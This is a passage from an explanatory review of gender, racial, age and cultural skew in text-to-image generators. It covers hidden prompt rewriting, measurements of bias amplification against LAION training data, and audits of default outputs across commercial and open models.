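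India's high default score fits the pattern across the 27 countries, where default scores rose with population (a correlation of 0.64) and had no relation to income per person (−0.03). This is surprising if one expects the web to favour rich countries. But the raters came from online work platforms, South Africa was the only African country, and most of the other countries were European, so the study provides little evidence about the poorest places. Naik and Nushi included Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, and found those three furthest from the default scenes of both their models, while the United States and Germany were among the closest.

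Later evidence suggests the remedy works less well for such countries. In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) had people from ten countries compare generated pictures with real ones from their own culture. The models did worse for Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Indonesia than for countries better represented in the data. Each country had only three raters, so the ranking of individual countries is uncertain.

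A picture can also be both recognisable and stereotyped. Basu and colleagues asked for "a typical" house or wedding whenever they named a country, which favours the most predictable version, and a rater who recognises one Japanese street may not mind that all the others look the same. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) measured variety directly by comparing real photographs with generated ones for prompts of the form "photo of a house in Japan", with 250 pictures for each combination of object and country. Precision, the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones, was moderate to high. Recall, the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated ones, was close to zero. The generated pictures were believable but covered almost none of the variety in the real photographs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the real photographs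 show objects in all sorts of settings and the short prompts tended to produce close-ups.

People who live in a place notice which version of it the models repeat. For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South looked for harmful pictures by writing prompts about their own areas. Prompts for ordinary streets, homes and workplaces produced images of poverty and dirt, as did a prompt about a boy studying physics at a high school in Jharkhand, in eastern India. "South Indian street vendor" produced almost only dark-skinned people, and a prompt about an Indian child playing near construction produced images of children working on a building site. Because the participants were looking for failures, their examples show what can happen but not how often.

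The language a prompt is written in can have a similar effect even when the text names no country. In *SoS* (2026), Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of the pictures it made from Finnish prompts, often as part of a snowy forest.

### Prompts that users never see

Many commercial generators already use a language model to make vague prompts more specific before the image model receives them, and users usually can't switch this off or see the rewritten prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They started from 280 everyday subjects such as "a living room", first in English with no place named, then with a place added and the text translated into a local language.

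The score measures how far the meaning of the rewritten prompt moved from that of the version with no place, where 0 means no change. Prompts for the United States moved least on all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by those for the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Prompts for Finland, written in Finnish, reached 0.47. Translation may account for part of the difference, because the American and British prompts stayed in English.

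In Finnish and Swiss prompts, the rewriters added at least one of ten characteristic words, such as "snow" or "chalet", for most of the 280 subjects, including politics and advertising. They added pyramids and pharaohs to prompts about Egypt, and sombreros, cacti and mariachi bands to prompts about Mexico.

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changes the pictures by giving original and rewritten prompts for four English-speaking countries to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts produced pictures with more distinctive national features. Kangaroos and the outback became characteristic of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only after rewriting. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and curry even with the original prompts. Since the image models and settings stayed the same, this is good evidence that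 the rewriting causes some of the stereotyping, at least for OpenAI's rewriter, the only one in this part of the study.

Automatic prompt rewriting also complicates the advice to write more detailed prompts. If a user types "a living room in Australia", a second model may add a kangaroo to the prompt before the image generator receives it. Some of the stereotypes that people attribute to image models probably begin in this step, which a developer could change without retraining the generator.

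### Who has to say more

Specific prompts work best for a single user who knows what the picture should show, but they do much less to change the overall mix of pictures. Suppose a generator shows women in 13% of its pictures when the prompt is "a mechanic". If one user in ten asks for a female mechanic and always gets one, and the other nine don't mention gender, women appear in about 22% of all the pictures. The default still determines most of the mix because most users in this example don't specify gender.

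Some users also have to do more of this extra work than others. In the Basu study, Americans got nearly the same result whether or not the prompt named their country, while Greek and Japanese users had to name theirs to reach a similar score. Captions follow the same pattern, because someone has to write down the details of people who differ from the default.

A general request for fairness could spare users from naming a group, but its effects are mixed. Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas on the three models with the strongest stereotypes. Differences between groups fell by 31% on average. Flux also gave each group more varied designs, while GPT Image 1 and Qwen-Image moved towards a single safe design for everyone. The changes in variety weren't statistically significant overall.

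Dai and colleagues tried to automate the correction by rewriting neutral prompts or adjusting their numerical representation. A combined score for lower bias and faithfulness to the prompt improved by up to 9.5 points when the system was given the stereotype a scene tended to produce, but by at most 2.9 when it had to look up a likely stereotype in a database. Users face the same difficulty, because they can specify a detail only if they notice that the prompt has left it open.

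## Do image models exaggerate the skew in their data?

If web data alone explains a model's defaults, groups of people should appear in its pictures in the same proportions as in its training images, whereas any skew added by training and sampling should make the pictures more skewed than the data. Testing this requires access to the training images, so most of the evidence comes from LAION and early versions of Stable Diffusion.

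Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than comparable training data, but some researchers use the term for a different comparison. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares generated images with the US workforce. By that measure, Flux models exaggerated the female majority in mostly female occupations more often than they reduced it, while Stable Diffusion models did the reverse.

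Whether a model appears to exaggerate skew can depend on which of the two baselines is used. Women are 16% of US engineers but 25% of the engineers pictured in the LAION example from the previous section. A generator that showed 20% women would exaggerate the skew in its data but understate the skew in the workforce. Only the comparison with the data can show whether the model added to the skew.

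### One occupation, four prompts

Seshadri and colleagues calculate amplification for each occupation as

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split, so a positive result means the output is more skewed than the data.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 exaggerated the gender skew in its training images of mechanics with one prompt and reduced it with another. In a random sample of 500 training images with "mechanic" in the caption, 17.6% of the people were women, which is 32.4 percentage points from an even split. For "A photo of the face of a mechanic", the model showed women in 1.6% of its pictures, which is 48.4 points from an even split, so the skew grew by 16 points. For "A photo of a mechanic at work", it showed 35.3% women, which is 14.7 points from an even split,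 so the skew shrank by 17.7 points.

The other occupations vary just as much. The figures below are percentages of women.

| Occupation | Training images | "the face of" | "A portrait photo" | "smiling" | "at work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 17.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 35.3 |
| Attorney | 29.2 | 42.8 | 9.4 | 43.1 | 65.1 |
| Surgeon | 30.2 | 82.5 | 15.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| Supervisor | 65.2 | 18.3 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
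| Nurse | 88.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The formula doesn't work well for supervisors, who are mostly women in the training images and mostly men in the output. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations whose majority gender switched. Nine of the 62 occupations switched with all four prompts. Women were 52.6% of painters in the data and an average of 17.5% in the output.

Neither explanation easily accounts for these reversals, because a model would preserve a clear majority if it copied its data and enlarge that majority if it exaggerated the skew. The average amplification leaves out some of the model's largest departures from its data.

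### Which captions count as comparable?

The full test used 500 pictures for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts, or 124,000 per model. CLIP labelled the gender of each person, and its labels matched the majority view of seven human raters on 98% of a 200-image sample. Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the gender skew by an average of 12.57 points compared with random training images for the same occupations.

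The team then asked whether those training images were a fair comparison. The prompts never mentioned gender, but more than half of the captions did, through words such as "woman", pronouns or first names. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so the training images without gendered captions are more skewed. Using only those images for the comparison reduced the average amplification to 8.66 points.

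Captions also differed from the prompts in meaning. In the random sample, "president" could refer to the head of Planned Parenthood or the Indiana Pacers' president of basketball operations, while the model usually drew a national leader. The team used SBERT, a program that turns sentences into embeddings, to find the 500 captions closest to each prompt. For "president", most of these described world leaders, often American presidents.

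| Training images used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions with the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| The same, without gendered captions | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions, without gendered ones | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Nearly two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears in the last row, which compares the same generated pictures with different training images.

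Mechanics are an example of this. At the captioning rates given in the previous section, removing pictures whose captions mention gender lowers the share of women from 17.6% to about 9%, which reduces the amplification for the "face" prompt from 16 points to about 7. Women's share of the output for that prompt is 48.4 points below an even split. Of that gap, 32.4 points match the skew in all the mechanic pictures, and another 8.7 match the extra skew among pictures whose captions don't mention gender. The remaining 7.3 points could come from the model, its settings or other differences between captions and prompts.

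The increase averaged 4.35 points, but it also varied widely by prompt. It was 1.11 points for the "face" prompt, which the team couldn't distinguish from zero, and 8.72 for the "portrait" prompt, which was clearly above zero. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that subtler mismatches in wording may explain the rest. Guidance is another plausible cause, since they generated every picture at a guidance scale of 7.5, which in theory strongly exaggerates differences.

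### Using the captions as prompts

To remove the mismatch between prompts and training captions entirely, Seshadri and colleagues used the captions themselves as prompts and generated ten pictures for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. It was 0.69 when GPT-3.5 paraphrased the captions first, so the model wasn't just recalling captions it had memorised. They conclude that the model "nearly mimics biases from the data" when prompts and captions match.

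Part of that result is unsurprising, because the model followed the caption 98.4% of the time when it stated the person's gender, which leaves almost no room for amplification. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points, or 2.49 after paraphrasing.

Even those captions can indicate a person's gender, as in "Muscular bearded athlete drinks water after good workout session in city park". With such detailed captions, a model could exaggerate heavily and still get a low score. Suppose 30% of an occupation's captions describe scenes where 95% of the people are women, and the other 70% describe scenes where 5% are. Women then make up 32% of the training images. A model that always drew the likelier gender would show women in 30% of its pictures, an amplification of only 2 points. Given a short prompt that fitted all these scenes equally well, the same model would never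 show a woman, an amplification of 32 points.

The experiment shows that Stable Diffusion uses the details in a caption, but it is weak evidence about what the model does when a prompt lacks them. The fall to 4.35 points is better evidence that the model mostly reproduces the skew in its data, because those pictures came from short prompts.

Critics can reply that people type short prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that few users would write prompts like training captions. Someone who asks for the face of a mechanic gets a woman less than 2% of the time, however much of the gap the captions explain. The larger figure of 12.57 points is the relevant one for comparing the output with all the pictures of mechanics in the data.

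The larger of the two figures describes the skew that users see, and the smaller one helps to find its cause. If caption habits cause most of the gap, changing the sampler will have a limited effect. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type.

### What "60–70% explained" means

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and output across many more words. They used two lists of social categories, which include occupations, roles such as "client" and "homeowner", and adjectives. For each category, they found every LAION-400M image that had the word in its caption and showed only women or only men. They defined data bias as the percentage of these images that showed women. They kept only categories with at least 100 captions, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other.

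To measure the output, the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by each of 3,710 categories. They aimed for 100 pictures per category from each model, or 742,000 in total. They kept only pictures that showed one person whose gender another model could label, and generated up to 500 per category to find 100 that qualified.

They then fitted a straight line that predicts the share of women in the output from the share in the data. The quality of such a fit is

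R² = 1 − (variation around the line ÷ total variation)

R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for 1.4. An R² of 0 means the line explains none of the variation between categories, and 1 means every category lies exactly on it.

CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so the team compared how strongly it associated each word with photographs of women and of men. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 with photographs from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets. The claim that direct co-occurrence in the data explains 60–70% of gender bias in the models comes from these results.

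The 60–70% figure refers to differences between categories. If LAION shows more women for one word than for another, the models will usually produce more women for that word too. This doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias, or that the models caused the rest.

R² can't measure amplification either, because it doesn't indicate the slope of the line. Suppose a model doubled every departure from an even split, so that 40% women in the data became 30% in the output and 55% became 60%. Every category would lie on the line and R² would be 1, even though the model exaggerated every skew.

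Even the most extreme amplification can give a high R². If the share of women in the data were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across categories, a model that showed only the majority gender for each category would have an R² of 0.75. The results from Girrbach and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that the data influences the direction of the skew, but they do not establish its size.

The unexplained part could also arise because other words in the captions matter, the relationship is not linear, or the models amplify some associations more than others. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in for its training data. The dataset measure also includes captions that state the person's gender, and Seshadri and colleagues found that including these captions can hide much of the skew relevant to a short prompt.

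The figure covers gender only. Girrbach and colleagues also tested race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the pictures for each category showed people who weren't white. They suggest testing race with rebalanced data.

### Training on altered data

A correlation across categories can't show what would happen if the data changed. The more direct test is to train a model on data with known proportions, then change either the data or the model and train again.

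Some small experiments use no prompts, so mismatched captions can't explain their results. In the CelebA test by Hakemi and colleagues, 58.3% of the training faces were women. The shallowest network produced 59.7% women and the deepest produced 71.2%, so the extra skew must come from the model or the training process.

Balanced data doesn't guarantee balanced output either. In *Gaussian Harmony* (2023), researchers trained diffusion models on subsets of FairFace that were balanced by race, age and gender, but the output was still unbalanced. On FairFace the output leaned towards men, while a model trained on FFHQ, a set of portraits from Flickr, produced too few older faces. Exaggeration of a majority can't explain a shift away from an even split, because an even split has no majority.

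*Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found that generative adversarial networks, the older type of generator used in PULSE, showed significantly less bias than diffusion models trained on the same kinds of data. This is surprising because generative adversarial networks have a reputation for neglecting rarer examples. The study also found that diffusion models trained on few pictures tended to copy them, so a model in a small experiment can look faithful to its data simply because it has memorised the pictures.

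The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, is another possible source of skew in text-to-image models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate the encoder's effect from that of LAION.

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, isolated this effect by training a small diffusion model from scratch. They created 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. For the text input, they used older word embeddings in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", "philosopher" is closer to "man", and "person" is about equally close to both.

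| Prompt | Women in training images | Women in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 50% | 59.6% |
| "person" | 50% | 50.4% |
| "philosopher" | 50% | 44.6% |

The skew follows the embeddings even though the pictures are balanced, probably because a network responds similarly to similar inputs. If the embedding for "nurse" resembles the one for "woman", some of what the network learned from pictures labelled "woman" carries over to "nurse".

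The effect is modest, and the sample is small. The team generated 170 pictures per prompt at only 64 by 64 pixels and discarded many that were unclear, leaving 109 nurses and 130 philosophers. The result for philosophers alone could easily be chance, but the 15-point gap between the two occupations probably isn't. Discarding more than a third of the nurse pictures could also have changed the proportions if pictures of one gender were more often unclear.

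*CLIP the Bias* (2024) found that fine-tuning CLIP models on balanced data was effective against representation bias, which concerns how often each group appears, but less effective against association bias, which concerns what each group appears with. Association bias matters more for a prompt such as "a mechanic".

The effect of new data can depend on the size of the model. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on a larger collection of 2 billion image-text pairs. The models were tested on 597 standardised portraits, with eight possible labels that included "human being" and "criminal". In the larger models, training on the larger collection raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it lowered the probability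 by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men.

These models are classifiers, and the two collections differ in size and content, so the percentages don't apply to image generators. But the same change in data made one model more biased and another less so, which makes it hard to assign a fixed share of the blame to the data.

The closest test for image generators trained at a larger scale is OpenAI's comparison of GLIDE models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. It is good evidence that changing the data can change what a model produces by default, but it can't measure amplification without counts.

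### An experiment to separate the causes

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask what share of women the training data should contain if a developer wants a generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Using the target share isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues write that no current training method gives the desired result. They also point out a lack of studies that connect data to output across all the stages of training.

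Hall and colleagues found that image classifiers amplified skew mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model was learning. Something similar might happen in generators. A close-up of a face shows gender clearly but gives few clues to the person's job, while a picture of someone at work can show tools. This would fit the results for mechanics, where the share of women rose from 1.6% in the "face" pictures to 35.3% in the pictures at work. It doesn't fit the results for engineers, where the share fell from 2.6% to zero.

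In a more decisive experiment, researchers would train a text-to-image model from scratch on data whose proportions they had set. They could randomly assign each of 60 occupations a share of women between 10% and 90%, then measure how a single model's output responds to many different shares. Random assignment would break the usual link between an occupation's share in the data and its stereotype elsewhere, which a correlation like the one in LAION-400M can't do.

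The researchers would then repeat the training with one change at a time:

- Captions that mention gender equally often for men and women, compared with captions that follow ordinary habits.
- A text encoder trained on the same altered data, compared with a standard one.
- Networks of different sizes and depths.

Each version would need enough data to prevent copying and several training runs with different random starting points, to show how much the results vary by chance. Researchers would also need to test guidance and the number of sampling steps, because Roos and colleagues found that these settings alone can reduce or amplify a skew. They could run these tests on the finished models without retraining them.

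If the model reproduces its data, women should make up about 30% of the output when they make up 30% of the training images with comparable captions, and about 70% when they make up 70%. If it amplifies the skew, those output shares might be 15% and 85%. If stereotypes enter through the text encoder, the output would show different shares of women for nurses and mechanics even if their shares in the data were the same.

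The skew in a model's images probably can't be divided into one percentage from the data and another from the model, because their effects depend on each other. For example, if a blank prompt produces an even split, guidance exaggerates an uneven split but doesn't change an even one, so how much skew it adds depends on how skewed the data was.

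## Who appears in generated images when the prompt does not say

Researchers can study a commercial generator without access to its training images by entering "a person" a few hundred times and counting who appears. In counts from 2025 and 2026, nearly every generator showed mostly young adults, and most showed mostly white people, but some showed almost only men and others almost only women. The similarities in age and race are consistent with developers collecting pictures from much the same web, but the differences in gender suggest that the web alone does not determine who appears.

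The best-known audits date from 2023 and cover systems that few people still use. Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion and found that images generated from prompts for occupations and character traits exaggerated existing gender and racial gaps, according to a summary by Balestri. Luccioni and colleagues tested 150 occupations on Stable Diffusion and other generators and found what Gupta and Brown describe as pervasive male and white dominance. Nicoletti and Bass raised similar concerns in an investigation for Bloomberg. Together, these audits suggested that generators show a white man unless the prompt says otherwise. Newer evidence supports the finding about race better than the finding about gender.

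### Four ways to ask for nobody in particular

In January 2026, Balestri gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each system generated 400 images per prompt at its default settings, 3,200 in total. DeepFace, a face-labelling program, estimated the gender, age and race of the people shown.

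| Prompt | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini | Average age, GPT | Average age, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 33.7 | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% | 31.7 | 26.5 |

Gemini showed mostly women for every prompt, 93.7% overall. GPT showed mostly men, 70.6% overall, but its share of men was 72 percentage points lower for "someone" than for "a human being". GPT's overall figure therefore depends on which synonyms Balestri chose. An auditor who had tested only "someone" would have concluded that both systems mostly show women.

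Balestri suggests that the word "someone" has female associations in GPT Image 1.5. This doesn't seem to hold for image models in general. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* varied its prompts in nearly the same way, using "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague", and found no significant shift towards either gender in five open models. Those prompts also named an activity, a place, an object or a job, which may have mattered more than the word for the person. Another possible cause of the female skew in GPT Image 1.5 is its hidden prompt rewriting, which might turn "someone" into "a young woman" before the image is generated. Balestri treated both systems as black boxes, so the test can't separate these causes.

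A single adjective can have an even larger effect. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked three generators for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person or a competent person. They collected 64 images for each combination of generator and prompt in March and April 2025 and labelled gender by hand. The figures below are the percentages of images that showed women.

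| Generator | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4 | 45.3 | 28.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5 | 81.3 | 0 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 42.2 |
| All three | 73.4 | 71.4 | 23.4 |

Weinmann and colleagues predicted that the plain prompt "a person" would produce more men than women, but they found the opposite. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) showed 56 women in 64 pictures. They also predicted that adding "warm" to the prompt would produce more women, but it made almost no difference. Adding "competent" removed every woman from SDXL's output. With only 64 images, the true share of women for that prompt could still be as high as about 5%, but the reversal is far too large to be chance. Whether SDXL defaults to men or women therefore depends on the rest of the prompt.

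The study also compared portraits of "a man" with portraits of "a woman". Every person in DALL·E 3's portraits smiled, as did 97% of those in SDXL's, but hardly anyone in Midjourney's did. Where people smiled, the women smiled more broadly than the men. In portraits from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, men's faces filled more of the frame. A generator can therefore show equal numbers of men and women and still portray them differently.

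### White faces, different skin tones

Balestri found the two commercial systems almost identical by race. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people from Gemini and 96.9% of those from GPT as white. White people are about 11% of the world's population by the estimate used earlier. Gemini's 1,600 images included 42 people labelled Latino and 23 labelled Middle Eastern, but no one labelled Black or Asian. GPT's included 38 people labelled Black, six labelled Latino and six labelled Asian.

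GPT's faces had lighter skin on average than Gemini's for every prompt. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), GPT's averages were between 3.4 and 3.9, while Gemini's were between 4.2 and 5.1. The gap was widest for "a person", at 1.6 steps. Balestri also used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. For "a person", 94% of GPT's faces matched the two lightest types, compared with 28% of Gemini's.

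Part of the explanation is that a race label and a colour reading measure different things. DeepFace assigns a category from the whole face, and its "white" category includes both pale and olive skin. It may also label some Latino or Middle Eastern faces as white, but it doesn't label every face white. When Gupta and Brown ran it on pictures from Stable Diffusion, it labelled only 59% of them white.

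Balestri attributes Gemini's darker readings to women's make-up, since Gemini showed far more women than GPT. The figures for individual prompts don't fit this well. GPT's lightest average (3.42) was for "someone", the prompt that gave the most women, and its darkest (3.85) was for "an individual", where 92% of the people were men. At least 99% of the people Gemini showed were women for both "a person" and "someone", yet the averages were 5.14 and 4.49. Make-up may account for some of the gap between the two systems, but they probably also differ in how they render light and skin.

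The two measurements do agree that dark skin is rare. None of GPT's 1,600 faces matched either of the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types, and Gemini's highest share of such faces for any prompt was 6.3%.

### Models from China and the West

Wei and colleagues tested a wider range of developers, with four open models from Western groups and four from Chinese groups. Of the 56,000 faces they generated, the 8,000 relevant to defaults came from the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", with 1,000 per model. The FairFace classifier labelled them.

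| Model | Developer | Women | Black | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | Western | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% |
| Proteus | Western | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| SANA | Western | 95.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Hunyuan | Chinese | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% |
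| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% |
| World population | | 49.7% | 16.9% | 62.7% |

The share of women ranges from 3% to 95% across models, so the opposite gender skews in Balestri's test are not unique to Google and OpenAI. Each group of developers has at least one model that shows mostly men and one that shows mostly women.

Age is the most consistent attribute. On average, 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39, and adults over 60 were almost absent. The age skew remains when the comparison is with the population of the United States, Europe or China instead of the world. SANA was the extreme case, with more than 60% of its pictures showing white girls who looked between 10 and 19.

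The racial default is less uniform. More than 80% of the people generated by Proteus, SANA and Kolors were white, but the average across all eight models was 49%. That is more than four times the white share of the world population, but about half the share Balestri found in the two commercial systems. Hunyuan is the clear exception, with about 90% Asian faces. The other Chinese models produced fewer Asian faces than they would if they reflected China's population, which is about 91% Han Chinese. Some Western models look much less skewed when compared with the populations of the United States and Europe instead of the world.

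Wei and colleagues conclude that Western and Chinese models "converge on similar biases". They base this on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For gender, the divergence between the average Western model and the average Chinese model was 0.006. Between pairs of models within a group, it averaged 0.30 for the Western models and 0.13 for the Chinese ones. But two groups of four very different models can easily have similar averages. The Western models average 38% women and the Chinese ones 47%, but only FLUX Schnell, Kolors and Wan2.1 come within six points of either figure. The test shows that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to the gender of the people it generates, but not that the models resemble one another.

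Counting one attribute at a time can also hide the absence of people who combine several. Multiplying Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's shares of young people, women and Black people gives about 23 young Black women per 1,000 faces, but the model produced six. FLUX Schnell produced 19 against an expected 25, and Qwen-Image produced 17 against 21, but these shortfalls could be chance. Four models produced no young Black women, mainly because they hardly showed Black people of any age or gender. Across the eight models, young Black women averaged 1.3% of faces, compared with the 5.3% expected from world population figures.

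### Other languages and other moods

When Wei and colleagues repeated their English prompts in Chinese, the share of white faces went up for the Chinese models Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1. English prompts therefore can't be the reason these models show white people.

Kolors generated 46.2% women when prompted in English but 0.3% when prompted in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt didn't specify gender. None of the other three Chinese models changed this way. In an English-only audit, Kolors would have been one of the two most balanced models in the group.

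*BAFIS* (2026) found that, for most job categories, German prompts produced less gender skew than English prompts but more skew by ethnicity. The direct German prompts still produced more than 80% male faces on two of the models, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. German grammar may contribute to the male skew, because the traditional form of a job title is masculine.

Emotion words also change who appears. Wei and colleagues added "happy", "sad", "angry", "surprised", "disgusted" or "fearful" to the English prompt. "Angry" cut the share of people who looked 20 to 39 from 80% to 40% and raised the share who looked 40 to 59 from 8% to 54%. "Disgusted" raised the white share from 49% to 81% and cut the Asian share from 26% to 2%. Men made up about 58% of the people when the prompt had no emotion word, compared with about 73% for "fearful" and 74% for "sad". Only "happy" left the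 mix mostly unchanged.

The shift toward men for sadness and fear is surprising, because people tend to associate those emotions with women. The models seem to connect unpleasant emotions in general with older white men, possibly because women smile more often in web pictures, so an unsmiling face is more likely to be a man's. FairFace might also misjudge grimacing faces, but the team tested it on faces whose gender, race and age the prompt had specified, and found no errors large enough to explain the shifts.

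### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

A newer generator doesn't necessarily have a more balanced default. Gupta and Brown compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, half historically male and half historically female. They used five wordings for each occupation and generated 20 images per wording, for a total of 2,000 images from each version.

| Version | Men | White | Average distance from an even gender split |
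|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 60.7% | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | 29.1 points |

The share of men peaked with SDXL and then dropped, while the white share rose with every version. The white share's total rise of 5.3 points is more than chance would usually produce in samples this large, but it is small compared with the differences between developers. The white share for version 1.5 is close to that among people with a racial label in LAION-400M, which suggests that the older model kept roughly the proportions of its data. But different classifiers produced the two figures, and the occupations tested aren't a representative sample of the web.

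The last column shows why a lower share of men doesn't always mean less stereotyping. The share of men was seven percentage points lower in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than in version 1.5, but its occupations were just as far from an even gender split. Many of the additional women were in historically female jobs, where the share of men was 45%, compared with 65.5% for SDXL. Among pilots, the share of men rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions. The newest version was also the most sensitive to changes in wording.

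All four versions showed far too few women in some jobs where the real workforce is nearly balanced. In the figures Gupta and Brown use, women are 48% of US scientists, but they made up only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the generated images.

These percentages depend heavily on DeepFace, and a study with human labels gives reason to doubt them. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six open models and labelled gender by hand. They labelled every nurse from all six models, including SDXL, as a woman, whereas DeepFace labelled 40% of Gupta and Brown's SDXL nurses as men.

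The prompts differed, which may explain part of the gap. Gupta and Brown also generated all their images at 512 by 512 pixels, the normal size for the two older versions but half the normal width for the two newer ones. Images generated at the wrong size tend to be worse, which could affect both who appears and how DeepFace labels them. One of the two researchers checked 50 images by eye and found that DeepFace was right on 48, but a sample that small can't rule out a problem with one occupation. The peak at SDXL is therefore less certain than it looks from the statistics.

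Vandewiele and colleagues also found that five of the models showed surgeons as men in at least 92% of portraits, while FLUX.1-dev showed them as women in 77%. It also showed 83% of hospital directors and 91% of paramedics as women. Men made up 5% of its surgeons when the prompt included "beautiful portrait" and 67% when it included "corporate portrait". Such wording had little effect on Qwen-Image, whose surgeons were all men in every style.

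### From laundry to emergencies

Occupation prompts are an extreme test of gender defaults, and most people ask for other things too. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covered 3,217 prompts, including activities that American workers said they had recently done. Five open models each made 200 pictures per prompt. The analysis excluded pictures with no recognisable person and pictures that showed both men and women, leaving about 2.3 million.

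| Type of scene | Women |
|---|---|
| Looking after a baby | 88% |
| Shopping | 83% |
| Doing laundry | 68% |
| Regular work | 34% |
| Making or worrying about money | 24% |
| Watching films | 10% |
| Computer gaming | 9% |
| Mowing | 3% |

Men were the more common default overall, and women were the majority mainly in scenes that people already associate with women. Some of these imbalances reflect a real difference in who does the task, as with mowing. Men may also spend more time watching films, but any plausible difference is far too small to explain images that show nine men for every woman.

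The type of prompt also affected how extreme the results were. When prompts paired a person with an object, as in "a person and a cushion", the share of women formed a rough bell curve around 40%, and few objects produced only one gender. Most occupation prompts produced almost only men. Audits that test only occupations therefore make the models look more skewed than they are across ordinary requests. Larger models weren't noticeably more balanced than smaller ones.

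Models generate men by default more often when the scene is dangerous. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for scenes such as a car accident, a flat on fire or someone drowning in a river, and labelled the victim and the nearest bystander. When the prompt didn't describe the bystander, 86% of victims and 69% of bystanders were men. Older people were 8% of victims and 3% of bystanders, although they are not much safer than others from falls and fires.

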